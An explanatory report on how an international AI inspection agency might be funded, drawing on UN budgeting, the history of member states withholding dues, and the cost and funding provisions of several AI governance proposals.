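# How an international AI agency would be funded, and what control the money gives

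## How are international agencies paid for, and who decides?

An international agency is an organisation that governments create by treaty to do a job none of them can do well alone, such as writing safety rules for shipping or checking that nuclear material is not used in weapons. A secretary-general or director-general leads its permanent staff, called the secretariat, and its member states vote in an assembly. It cannot tax anyone on its own authority, so its money comes from members, donors, or charges that members allow it to collect.

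Researchers, politicians and companies have proposed several international agencies for artificial intelligence (AI). Some would only gather scientific evidence, while others would inspect AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), which reviews the budgets of 20 existing organisations, points out that the proposals often leave out how the agencies would be funded.

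### Where the money comes from

Assessed contributions are dues that member states must legally pay, under a formula they have agreed. The standard example is the United Nations (UN), where Article 17 of the Charter requires all 193 members to bear the organisation's expenses in proportions set by the General Assembly, in which every member has a seat. The dues cover the part of an agency's spending called the regular budget, and a table called the scale of assessments sets each member's percentage. The formula varies between agencies. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, bills its members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization bills its members by their share of international trade. Curl favours this kind of formula because the states that gain most from the organisation pay most of its costs.

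Voluntary contributions are money that a government or other donor chooses to give and can stop giving. The UN and the IAEA call this money extrabudgetary when they hold it outside the regular budget. The International Organization for Migration took 95% of its 2024 budget from voluntary contributions, and the World Health Organization (WHO) relies on them for over 75% of its budget. A donor can leave the money untied. If a government gives untied money to UNICEF, the UN children's fund, UNICEF and its board decide where to spend it. A donor can also earmark the money, which means the agency may spend it only on a purpose the donor names. Earmarks can be loose or tight. A donor to WHO might ask only that its gift be spent on vaccines, or might insist on coronavirus vaccines from factories in the donor's own country.

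Some agencies also have income of their own. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, earned 20.9% of its 2024 budget from charges such as publication sales and filing fees. Other agencies are funded by a levy, which is a compulsory charge on an activity and, unlike a fee, gives the payer no particular service in return. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay the victims of tanker spills, get their money from levies on companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. Assets can also provide income, as they do for the US Federal Reserve, a national body that funds itself from interest on what it owns. An agency with enough income of its own need not ask its members for more each year, although according to Curl, such income covers only part of the costs in most organisations.

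### A budget year at the UN

The UN budget cycle starts with a proposal from the secretariat. On 13 October 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres presented a $3.3 billion budget for 2027 to the Fifth Committee, the General Assembly's committee for money and administration, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). All 193 UN members sit on that committee. They also receive a detailed report with recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a smaller expert body that examines the proposal, as the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* explains.

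The members then bargain, usually until the last days of December. The Assembly adopted the $3.45 billion budget for 2026 on 30 December 2025 without a vote, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

The lack of a vote matters because, under consensus, a large payer can hold up a budget that it could not vote down. Votes on the budget are rare. When one happens, each country has one vote and a two-thirds majority decides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, a briefing for the US Congress. On the current scale, the 129 members with the smallest dues could pass a budget if everyone voted, though together they owe 1.7% of it. The United States objected to this, and in 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon Amendment, which threatened to cut US dues unless the UN took budget decisions by consensus. In December 1986 the Assembly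 resolved that the Fifth Committee should seek "the broadest possible agreement". Chen (2024) recounts this history in *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations*, a New York University study.

Once the budget has passed, the secretariat sends each member a letter stating what it owes, and the member has 30 days to pay. In 2026 the deadline fell on 8 February. Only 55 members met it, according to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2026), and together they owed about 29% of total dues. By 1 October, 143 members had paid in full, including China, which paid its $641 million on 1 September, but not the United States. Lateness alone carries no penalty. A member risks losing its General Assembly vote only when its arrears (unpaid dues) reach two years' worth.

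So the secretariat is allowed to spend money it may not have. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless more came in.

A 75-year-old rule used to make this worse. At the end of the year, the UN had to credit unspent money back to its members, including those in arrears, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it holds in cash. Xinhua reported that without the change, the UN would have had to give back $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of the 2026 regular budget.

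### How the UN divides the bill

The General Assembly fixes the scale of assessments every three years, on the principle that members should pay broadly according to their capacity. The Committee on Contributions, a panel of experts, calculates the scale. *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (UN General Assembly, 2024) sets out the rules for 2025 to 2027.

1. Take each country's gross national income, averaged over the past three and six years so that one good or bad year does not swing the result, and convert it to dollars, normally at market exchange rates.
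2. Subtract an allowance for the burden of external debt.
3. Give a discount to countries whose income per head is below the average for all members. The discount is 80% of the gap. If *y* is the country's income per head and *Y* the average, its assessable income falls by 0.8 × (1 − *y*/*Y*), so a country at half the average gets 40% off. Countries above the average make up the difference.
4. Apply the limits. No member pays less than 0.001%, none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%, and no member at all pays more than 22%.

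Twenty-eight UN members pay the minimum share, and each owed about $32,000 for 2026. The cap on the maximum share lowers the bill for only one member, the United States, and the others pay more to make up the difference. The US share used to be far higher, at nearly 40% in the UN's early years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*.

The ten largest payers owe 72% of the regular budget. The bills below are net of the credits the UN gives to countries that do not tax its employees' salaries.

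| Member | Share, 2025–27 | Net bill for 2026 | Date of full payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | over $760 million | not by 1 October |
| China | 20.004% | $641 million | 1 September |
| Japan | 6.930% | $222 million | 20 May |
| Germany | 5.692% | $182 million | 3 February |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $128 million | 14 January |
| France | 3.858% | $124 million | 12 February |
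| Italy | 2.813% | $90 million | 13 February |
| Canada | 2.543% | $81 million | 14 January |
| Republic of Korea | 2.349% | $75 million | 28 January |
| Russian Federation | 2.094% | $67 million | 25 March |

China's share has risen from 15.25% on the previous scale. Some of the experts who prepare the scale argued in the UN's *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) that the formula should give more weight to income per head, because a country's share of world income does not show what it can afford. The scale also shapes dues outside the UN's own budget. The Food and Agriculture Organization, which has its own members and dues, charges the United States 22% and China 20.006%, according to its *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). An AI agency that used the same scale would depend on these two states for 42% of its dues.

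### Where a payer can apply pressure

A government can use its money to influence an agency at four points: when members set the size of the budget, when they decide each member's share, when its own payment falls due, and when it offers extra money with conditions.

Cutting the total is the most open method, because it happens in a meeting where every member can object. Political scientists who study how governments control the officials they appoint treat budget cuts as a way to bring an international bureaucracy back into line when it follows its own aims, and Chen thinks this fits the attitude of American politicians to the UN over the past half-century. But cuts are hard to target. Ending a particular programme angers every member that values it, whereas cutting everything by the same percentage spreads the losses. *Death By A Thousand Cuts*, a 2026 commentary from New York University's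 Center on International Cooperation, argues that consensus therefore pushes members towards uniform cuts. If that is right, a member angry about one office of an agency will tend to get a smaller agency that still includes that office.

A formula largely determines how the bill is divided, but the ceiling on any one member's share is decided politically. By the late 1990s the United States had run up large arrears. In 1999 Congress adopted the Helms-Biden agreement, which offered to repay $926 million of them in stages if the UN met certain conditions, which included cutting the ceiling from 25% to 22%. The other members agreed, some of them resentfully. According to Chen, they did so partly because of intense American pressure and partly because they judged that keeping the United States engaged was worth the concession.

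The Helms-Biden bargain worked because the United States already owed the money. A single government has most freedom over the payment itself, because it needs no other member's consent to pay late or not at all. Deliberately refusing to pay some or all of one's dues is called withholding. In 2026 the United States made the release of more than $4 billion in unpaid contributions conditional on changes to staff benefits, senior posts, peacekeeping missions and a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. Guterres answered on 30 April that the dues were a treaty obligation and "non-negotiable". In August the US administration told Congress that it planned to pay part of the debt, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). At the end of September US arrears were still $4.26 billion, including $1.31 billion for the regular budget and the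 rest for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

Voluntary funding gives donors influence without any breach of law, because a donor can say what its gift is for and the agency must accept those terms or refuse the money. Some donors forbid an agency to spend their money in countries they have sanctioned, a restriction that the members as a whole may never have approved. Donors can also have influence without stating any condition. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. This is hard to prove, since an official who delays for fear of losing a donor has good reason to give another explanation. Camelli and Patz, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026), see the UN as a whole moving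 away from collective funding and towards conditional, donor-driven money.

### Two claims about the power of the purse

On one view, members that control an agency's funding can stop it if it exceeds its powers. The staff of any large organisation develop aims of their own, and governments cannot watch everything they do. But the staff need next year's money, which gives them a reason to stay within their mandate. If they exceed it anyway, the members can cut the budget without having to win a court case or rewrite a treaty.

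On the other view, whoever pays most steers the agency. Officials who fear for their budget will avoid findings that annoy a big contributor, even without a threat. In the extreme case, usually called capture, the agency serves its funders, or the industry it oversees, instead of its mandate.

Both views depend on an agency's fear of losing money. They disagree about who is likely to use that fear and for what purpose. Most members may support a cut because the agency has broken its rules, or one government may stop a payment because inspectors have found something embarrassing. These cases are different, but they can look much alike to the agency's finance department.

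Each claim is stronger for an AI agency than for most others. An inspectorate with real powers might enter data centres, examine the most valuable software in the world and order a developer to stop work. Officials could abuse such powers or leak what they learned, so governments would want a way to halt the agency without relying on its good behaviour. But the two largest payers on the UN scale, the United States and China, are also home to the leading AI developers, so they are the states the agency would most need to inspect. The IAEA has less of this problem because its two largest payers already have nuclear weapons and most of its inspections take place elsewhere. Curl expects that any decision by an AI agency that seemed to favour the United States or China would upset the other, and concludes that the agency should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped.

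Assessed contributions would not remove the problem, as the American arrears show. Curl puts the cost of an agency that enforces standards at very roughly $50 million to $500 million a year. On the UN scale, the American and Chinese dues would together come to between $21 million and $210 million. Either government could pay or refuse with a negligible effect on its own budget, but the agency would lose more than two-fifths of its dues if both refused.

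## Who would pay for an international AI agency under current proposals?

As of early December 2026, no international agency has the power to inspect an AI developer, and the governments that would have to create one disagree about whether to do so. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. He wanted the framework to include "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026) and urged members to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so pressing for it will be up to his successor.

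The United States had already rejected the idea. On 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI did not justify constraining it "with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, came to the same meeting to ask for international safeguards. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against dividing the world into rival camps.

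An agency could afford to lose the American dues. If it enforced standards and cost what Curl estimates, the United States would owe between $11 million and $110 million a year on the UN scale. Spreading that over the other members would raise each of their bills by 28%, and China's share would go from 20% to nearly 26%. The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, would depend on China at least as heavily if it used the UN scale without American membership. But without American membership, an agency's inspectors would have no right to enter data centres in the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is built.

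Who would pay depends largely on which governments set the agency up. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI governance as moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes. Perhaps a dozen rich countries would pay for a coalition's agency, the United States and China for a bilateral one, and all 193 member states for a UN agency.

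### What an agency would cost

The cost depends mostly on what the agency does. Curl sorted the 20 organisations whose budgets he reviewed into six groups by function, using categories suggested by the AI researchers Maas and Villalobos. He then used each group as a guide to what an AI organisation with the same function might cost. Annual spending ranged from about $10 million for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, to the $3 billion that member states spend on the International Space Station.

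| Function of the AI organisation | Estimated cost per year | Main difficulty Curl sees |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts of AI are subjective and date quickly |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | States resist giving up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | There are many developers to check |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–$1 billion | Each sector needs its own expertise |
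| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Chips and skilled staff are scarce |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Some regions lack reliable internet access |

Each range covers a factor of ten, so the table gives only the scale of a budget. Curl calls the existing bodies imperfect proxies. He expects a scientific panel on AI, for example, to cost more than the IPCC. Volunteer climate scientists write the IPCC's reports every five to seven years, and some already call the workload unsustainable. AI changes faster, so an AI panel would have to report more often and pay its experts. The UN now has such a body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published one brief on misbehaving AI agents in September 2026 and another on AI capacity-building in November.

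The IAEA is the model for enforcement, but Curl thinks an AI agency would have a harder job. Only a few countries build nuclear weapons, whereas companies, universities and governments all develop AI models. An agency could reduce its work by checking only the most capable models, which he says come from around 40 companies, but strict rules at that level might protect those companies from new competitors. It could instead check the specialised chips that AI needs, but the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply and have little reason to hand control of it to an international body. He concludes that politics is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The figures support his conclusion, since even $500 million is only about a seventh of the UN's regular budget for 2026.

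The bottom of the enforcement range looks too low. According to Curl, Britain alone gave its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, a budget of £100 million (about $132 million). An international inspectorate would need similar specialists and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Curl mentions the shortage of skilled staff only for joint research, but inspectors who can examine a leading company's newest model are just as hard to hire.

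### Five principles for raising the money

Curl's first principle is that dues should follow benefit. A joint research body could apply this by charging each country according to the number of researchers it sends. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%, so Italy would pay more than Germany under such a formula, despite its smaller economy. He would cap each member's dues and hire on merit, so that governments could not manipulate the count. He also suggests separating votes from payments, as CERN does by giving each member one vote regardless of how much it contributes.

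A formula that charges members by the size of their industry works less well for an inspectorate. A shipping nation gets a service from the regulator its tonnage pays for, but a country with many AI developers would mainly get inspections. Every country, including those with no AI industry, would benefit from the lower risk of accidents and misuse. Such a formula would therefore charge the most to the governments with the most reason to resent the agency. One answer is that the United States and China would each gain valuable assurance from inspections of the other, but they would have to want it before the formula could seem fair to them.

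The second principle combines leniency with penalties. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying CERN. CERN suspended Greece's fees for a time and let the country stay a member. An agency would need reserves to offer similar leniency. Curl wants members that simply do not pay to face penalties, such as losing services or their vote, as Lebanon did at the UN in 2023. An AI agency might cut off a defaulter's access to scientific reports, model evaluations, computing power or emergency help. These penalties would fall hardest on small countries with no other source of this help. The United States and China have their own laboratories and would miss little. Refusing emergency help could also harm countries that had paid, because a cyberattack that starts in one country can spread to others.

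Curl's third principle is that an agency should be able to do its core work without any voluntary contributions. Donors could still pay for peripheral work, such as one-off reports, where losing the money would not threaten the agency's existence. His fourth principle is that the agency should have formal rules for earmarked gifts. These gifts take up staff time, because officials have to raise the money, look after the donor and report on how they spent it. Curl takes his rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, and one of them would limit how much of a programme a single donor can fund.

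The fifth principle is that the agency should earn some of its own money. The International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of the technical standards it publishes for industry. Curl suggests that an AI agency could charge for audits. He counts 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products, and assumes that each would pay about $200,000 a year. He rounds the total to $10 million a year.

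The fees would raise exactly $9 million, which would cover 18% of a $50 million enforcement budget or less than 2% of a $500 million one. Even that is optimistic, because Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international oversight to focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and ten companies would pay only $2 million. The fee is also based on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that audits cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. If the agency spends about as much on each audit as it charges, the fees would leave nothing for the rest of its work.

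Companies could afford higher fees. American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each on complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and Curl cites this figure to show that his fee is modest. If 45 AI companies each paid the agency that much, it would collect $99 million. Covering the whole enforcement range would take a fee of between $1.1 million and $11 million per company. In 2024 Belfield put the cost of training a single leading model at $10 million to $100 million, counting only that model's share of the cost of the chips, and expected it to rise steeply. A fee of a few million dollars would add little to the richest developers' costs but would be a heavy expense for the smallest of the 45.

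Even if it charged companies for audits, the agency would still depend on governments. Companies would have to pay only if member states passed laws requiring the audits, and a state could repeal its law. The agency would then lose both the fees from that country's developers and its access to them.

### The finance clauses in two blueprints

The fullest draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers funding in a single sentence. The paper proposes a halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, offer the text as an illustration and note that they are not experts in international law. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would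 govern the agreement. Under Article III, its members would pay for the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the council would set. The council would also adopt the budget by consensus.

Other countries that joined would therefore owe nothing towards the regular budget and have no vote on it. If the two founders split the bill in proportion to their UN dues, the United States would pay 52% and China 48%. Either could cut the agency's income by about half by not paying, compared with about a fifth if all UN members funded it. The council could admit more members, which would spread the cost, but each new member would gain a veto.

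The consensus rule could also leave the agency without a budget. Under Article III, if council members cannot agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". An existing safety rule would therefore stay in force, but the article does not specify whether last year's budget would also continue.

Neither government would need to withhold money to restrain the agency. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, each council member could veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that would run the inspections. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change some limits immediately, for example by lowering the cap on computing power for training a model, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Refusing to pay would add little to these controls, though it would still let one government shut down work that the other wanted to continue.

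The two founders would also lose less than anyone else if the agency ran out of money. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, but the two countries' own intelligence services would keep a large role, and each government would pay for its own whatever happened to the shared budget. A founder that stopped paying into that budget would still know a good deal about what the other was doing, while smaller countries could lose their main source of information.

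Article III gives no cost estimate, but the workload would be large. Governments would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and update the register at least every 90 days. The technical body would approve transfers of AI chips, coordinate monitoring at the declared sites and review the code for medium-sized training runs. This is far more work than auditing 45 companies, so Curl's $500 million may not be enough.

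Belfield's plans for an International AI Agency and a supporting Secure Chips Agreement cover inspections in some detail but include neither a budget nor a rule on who would pay. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. The agreement would deny large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.

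Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the national AI safety institutes and a series of international summits, which suggests that national governments would pay at the start. Each government funds its own institute, and the government hosting a summit provides the secretariat. The sums can differ greatly. When Britain's institute had £100 million, the American one had $10 million. This resembles voluntary funding, because a government that dislikes the joint work can cut its own institute without breaking a treaty. Belfield would like the summits to have a permanent, independent secretariat, but he does not say who would pay for that either.

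Access to chips could also help an agency collect its dues, although Belfield does not propose this. If the chips agreement treated unpaid dues as a breach, a country that didn't pay could lose its supply of new chips, a much harsher penalty than losing a vote. The threat would work on countries that import chips, but it would be weakest against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and whose cooperation the agreement would need.

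Belfield thinks an agency of the United States and its allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes both the United States and China. Such an agency would depend more on American money. Eight of the ten largest payers to the UN are the United States and its allies. If only those eight belonged to the agency and they kept their relative shares on the UN scale, the United States would owe about 44% of the dues, twice its present share at the UN. Adding smaller allies would lower the figure somewhat.

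### Paying for a share in the technology

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would build the most advanced AI systems together. Its financial plan is clearer because members would get something for their money. He expects the computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would probably borrow their part, and sharing the project would spread the debt between them. Companies and institutional investors would invest in the hope of a return.

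Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States sorted its partners into three tiers. The tiers differed in how much partners paid, how much technology they received, what contracts their companies could bid for and how soon they got their aircraft. Allies could also contribute more than cash. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, have companies that the chip supply chain depends on, and Canada has cheap energy and skilled researchers. He thinks these resources would give allies some leverage over the United States because it needs them.

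In a project of this kind, contributors agree that those who pay more get more influence. This would be dangerous in an inspectorate, where a country in the top tier might expect gentler inspections. The partnership would also make governments and companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet co-owners of the systems that an inspectorate would have to examine.

| Proposal | Main task | Who would pay | Who would decide the budget |
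|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Halt work towards superintelligence | Executive Council members, at first the United States and China | The same members, by consensus |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Standards, monitoring, benefit-sharing | Not specified | Not specified |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Control exports of advanced chips | Not specified | Not specified |
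| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Build advanced AI | The United States, allies and companies | Joint decisions, details open |

### Money for access to AI

Outside these blueprints, most public appeals for money concern access to AI, not oversight of it. The Bridgetown summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together on regional pools of AI chips, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap between countries, with a target of $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. The lower figure is twice Curl's highest estimate of an enforcement agency's annual cost.

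Belfield reports that in 2024 Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the AI summit in France, called for a €500 million International Fund for Public Interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. She also called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards, but Belfield gives no funding figure for it.

Donors have good reasons to prefer this kind of spending. A government can show voters the data centre it helped build abroad, and a technology company may gain customers there. Funding inspections brings neither benefit, and the company may be among those inspected.

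The preference matters if one agency does both jobs, as Belfield recommends. Curl's ranges are $50 million to $500 million a year for enforcement and $1 billion to $10 billion for sharing benefits. At both the low and high ends, enforcement would account for about 5% of the combined spending. If dues paid for the inspectors and donors for the rest, about 95% of the agency's money would be voluntary. The inspectors could carry on if every donor left, provided their money stayed in a separate account. But their director-general would still have to consider the risk of losing donations before publishing a finding that embarrassed a major donor.

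## What happens when a large member withholds its UN dues?

Dues are meant to be safer than donations because members have a legal duty to pay them. But the UN cannot seize a government's assets or take it to a court that could enforce the debt. The Charter's only penalty for not paying, in Article 19, is the loss of the member's vote in the General Assembly.

### How much a member can hold back

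A member loses its vote when its arrears equal or exceed the dues it owed for the previous two full years. Dues for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the UN's tribunals all count.

For example, a member whose dues are $100 million a year might stop paying. After one year it owes $100 million and can still vote. After two years it owes $200 million and loses its vote. If it has paid even one dollar in the meantime, it is under the $200 million limit and keeps its vote. It can therefore withhold almost $200 million without any penalty, but only once. From the third year on, it has to pay about $100 million a year to stay under the limit, while still owing the UN nearly $200 million.

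The limit also falls when the budget falls, so a government that withholds money to force budget cuts lowers its own limit if it succeeds. If the Assembly cut spending by 10%, this member's dues would drop to $90 million a year and, after two years, its limit would be $180 million. It would then have to pay off $20 million of old debt to keep its vote.

The United States and China together owe 42% of the UN's regular dues. They could withhold almost 84% of a year's budget between them before their arrears reached the limit at which members lose their General Assembly vote. An AI agency that divided its dues the same way and had the same penalty would need reserves worth about ten months of spending to cover that shortfall.

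Chen reports that several governments deliberately keep their arrears just below the limit. In 2019 the Secretary-General estimated that a one-year limit would have brought in another $262 million that year, from 48 members that would otherwise have faced losing their votes. But the two-year limit is in the Charter, and amending it requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). As permanent members, the United States and China could each block the change.

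The Assembly can excuse a member that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. At the start of 2024, ten countries were over the limit. None was a large payer, and three had been excused: the Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia.

### The refusals of the 1960s

The first big test was a dispute over peacekeeping. The UN sent a force to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and a much larger one to the Congo in 1960, and the Assembly billed all members for both. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, arguing that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could authorise such forces and decide who paid for them. France paid for the Suez force but not for the Congo force.

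In July 1962 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held by nine votes to five that peacekeeping costs were expenses of the organisation under Article 17 of the Charter, so members had to pay their shares. The United States had argued for this result in the case, known as *Certain Expenses*, telling the court that "the language of Article 17 is mandatory". After the ruling, Congress urged the UN to act at once to get prompt payment from all members. The Assembly accepted the court's opinion that December, but it was advisory and did not bind governments, and the Soviet Union and France still did not pay.

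By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union and several of its allies had passed the two-year limit on arrears, and France was about to. The United States wanted to apply Article 19, but many other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave if it lost its vote. The delegates avoided a confrontation by hardly voting. They settled urgent business in private consultations, after which the Assembly's president announced that nobody objected. Albania forced a single vote in February 1965, on whether to continue this way.

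In August 1965 the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told the other members that the United States would no longer insist on the penalty. He added that if other countries could make exceptions to the shared duty to pay, the United States reserved the right to do the same. The Assembly went back to normal voting in September. The Soviet government did not promise until 1987 to clear its peacekeeping arrears.

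The Soviet Union and France both claimed the Assembly had exceeded its powers, the kind of abuse that control of the money is supposed to prevent. The court disagreed, but their refusal to pay still had an effect. The UN sold bonds to governments to cover part of the shortfall. The refusal also changed how the UN paid for the force it sent to Cyprus in 1964, which relied on voluntary contributions and on the countries that supplied the troops. The UN did not start charging members dues for that force until 1993.

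### How Congress began to withhold

From the 1980s onwards, the United States used the exception it had reserved. It first delayed its payments. The American financial year starts on 1 October, three months before the UN's, so until 1980 the government could pay early and regularly did. Between 1981 and 1983 it moved the payment to the following financial year. According to Chen, it has never moved the payment back, so the UN normally waits at least nine months for its largest contribution.

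Congress also began to attach conditions. A 1983 law withheld the American share of funding for UN programmes that benefited the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Kassebaum-Solomon Amendment of 1985 called for votes on budget matters in proportion to what each member paid, which went much further than the consensus budgeting that eventually resulted. Without that change, the United States would pay no more than 20% of the budget, instead of its existing 25% share.

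The Assembly responded in December 1986 with resolution 41/213, which called for broad agreement in the Fifth Committee, asked a smaller committee that reviews the UN's programme plans to keep deciding by consensus, and approved plans to reduce the UN's staff. The resolution kept the rule of one vote for each country, so consensus budgeting is a practice rather than a legal requirement. A two-thirds majority could legally overrule the United States in any year, but the practice has lasted for four decades.

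Chen points out that Congress kept withholding money after the concession, even though the new practice made it unlikely that the Assembly would adopt a budget over American objections. Other members had reason to conclude that meeting one set of demands would lead to another.

US laws passed in 1990 and 1994 barred American money for any UN body that gave the Palestinians the standing of a member state. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying. Losing its vote there in 2013 did not persuade it to pay. In 2017 the first Trump administration decided to leave, and Chen lists the accumulated arrears among the administration's main justifications for leaving. UNESCO could have recovered the money only by reversing its members' decision to admit Palestine.

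A law of this kind can also influence UN decisions when no money is withheld. In May 2024 the General Assembly was negotiating a resolution to give Palestine extra rights, and some delegates worried about losing American funding. The final text included a paragraph confirming that Palestine was still an observer without a vote. Chen thinks the paragraph helped avoid a cut.

In other cases no reform can release the money. In 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25% of peacekeeping costs, which was below the share the UN charged. It raised the cap for most of the years from 2001 to 2016 but has not done so since the 2017 financial year. By 2024 the United States owed the UN $1.1 billion because of the cap.

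### The Helms-Biden law

By the late 1990s the United States was in danger of losing its General Assembly vote, the Congressional Research Service reports. Senators Jesse Helms, a Republican critic of the UN, and Joseph Biden, a Democrat, feared that the debt had grown so large that withholding no longer led to reforms. Under their law, the United States offered to clear $926 million of the debt in three stages. President Clinton signed the law on 29 November 1999, about a month before the UN would have applied the next year's limit on unpaid dues. The United States kept its vote by making a payment in December.

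| Stage | Amount | Main conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | No UN taxes on Americans, no standing UN army, no interest charged on arrears | The administration certified that the UN met them, and paid in 1999 |
| Second | $475 million, plus $107 million the UN owed the United States | A 22% ceiling on regular dues and a 25% ceiling on peacekeeping dues | The UN met the first and missed the second; Congress relaxed it and released the money in 2001 |
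| Third | $244 million | A 22% ceiling at several other UN agencies, independent inspectors there, and more access for American auditors | Congress relaxed the terms again in 2002 and released the money |

The UN already met the first set of conditions, since it had no army of its own and taxed nobody. The second set was about money, and Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, spent much of 2000 persuading other governments to accept higher bills. Many had already set their budgets for 2001, so the media owner Ted Turner completed the deal by giving about $34 million to cover the difference for a year, in effect paying part of a government's dues.

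The ceiling on regular dues is still 22%, down from 25%. At the size of the 2026 budget, that cut shifts about $100 million a year to the other members. The American share of peacekeeping costs fell from over 30% but never reached 25%, and is now 26.15%. The agreement cleared most of the old arrears, but it left out about $500 million that the United States disputed and did not remove the causes of new arrears.

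The United States lost some influence during the dispute. In 1996 it lost its seat on the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which scrutinises the budgets that Washington was trying to improve by withholding money. Many diplomats blamed the unpaid dues. In May 2001 the United States also lost its seat on the Commission on Human Rights. The arrears were only one of several grievances behind that vote, and the ballot was secret, so nobody can say how much they mattered.

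### The American debt in 2025 and 2026

The current dispute is larger. By the end of September 2025, the United States owed the UN $3.88 billion. Chen estimated in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, on his blog casquebleu, that the total could pass $5.3 billion in 2026 and that Washington would then have to pay about $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. He thought a payment of that size highly unlikely. He also noted that a member that loses its Assembly vote keeps its Security Council vote and any veto, so Article 19 is a weaker threat to the United States than to most countries.

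The Trump administration paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" in January 2026. The administration paid $160 million in February. By 30 April the US owed $2.04 billion to the regular budget, 73% of what all members owed. It also owed $2.25 billion for peacekeeping.

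On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it would pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, ABC News reported. Some Republicans objected, and a congressional aide complained that the notices were not firm enough against funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The UN received $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and the full $725 million on 15 September, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026).

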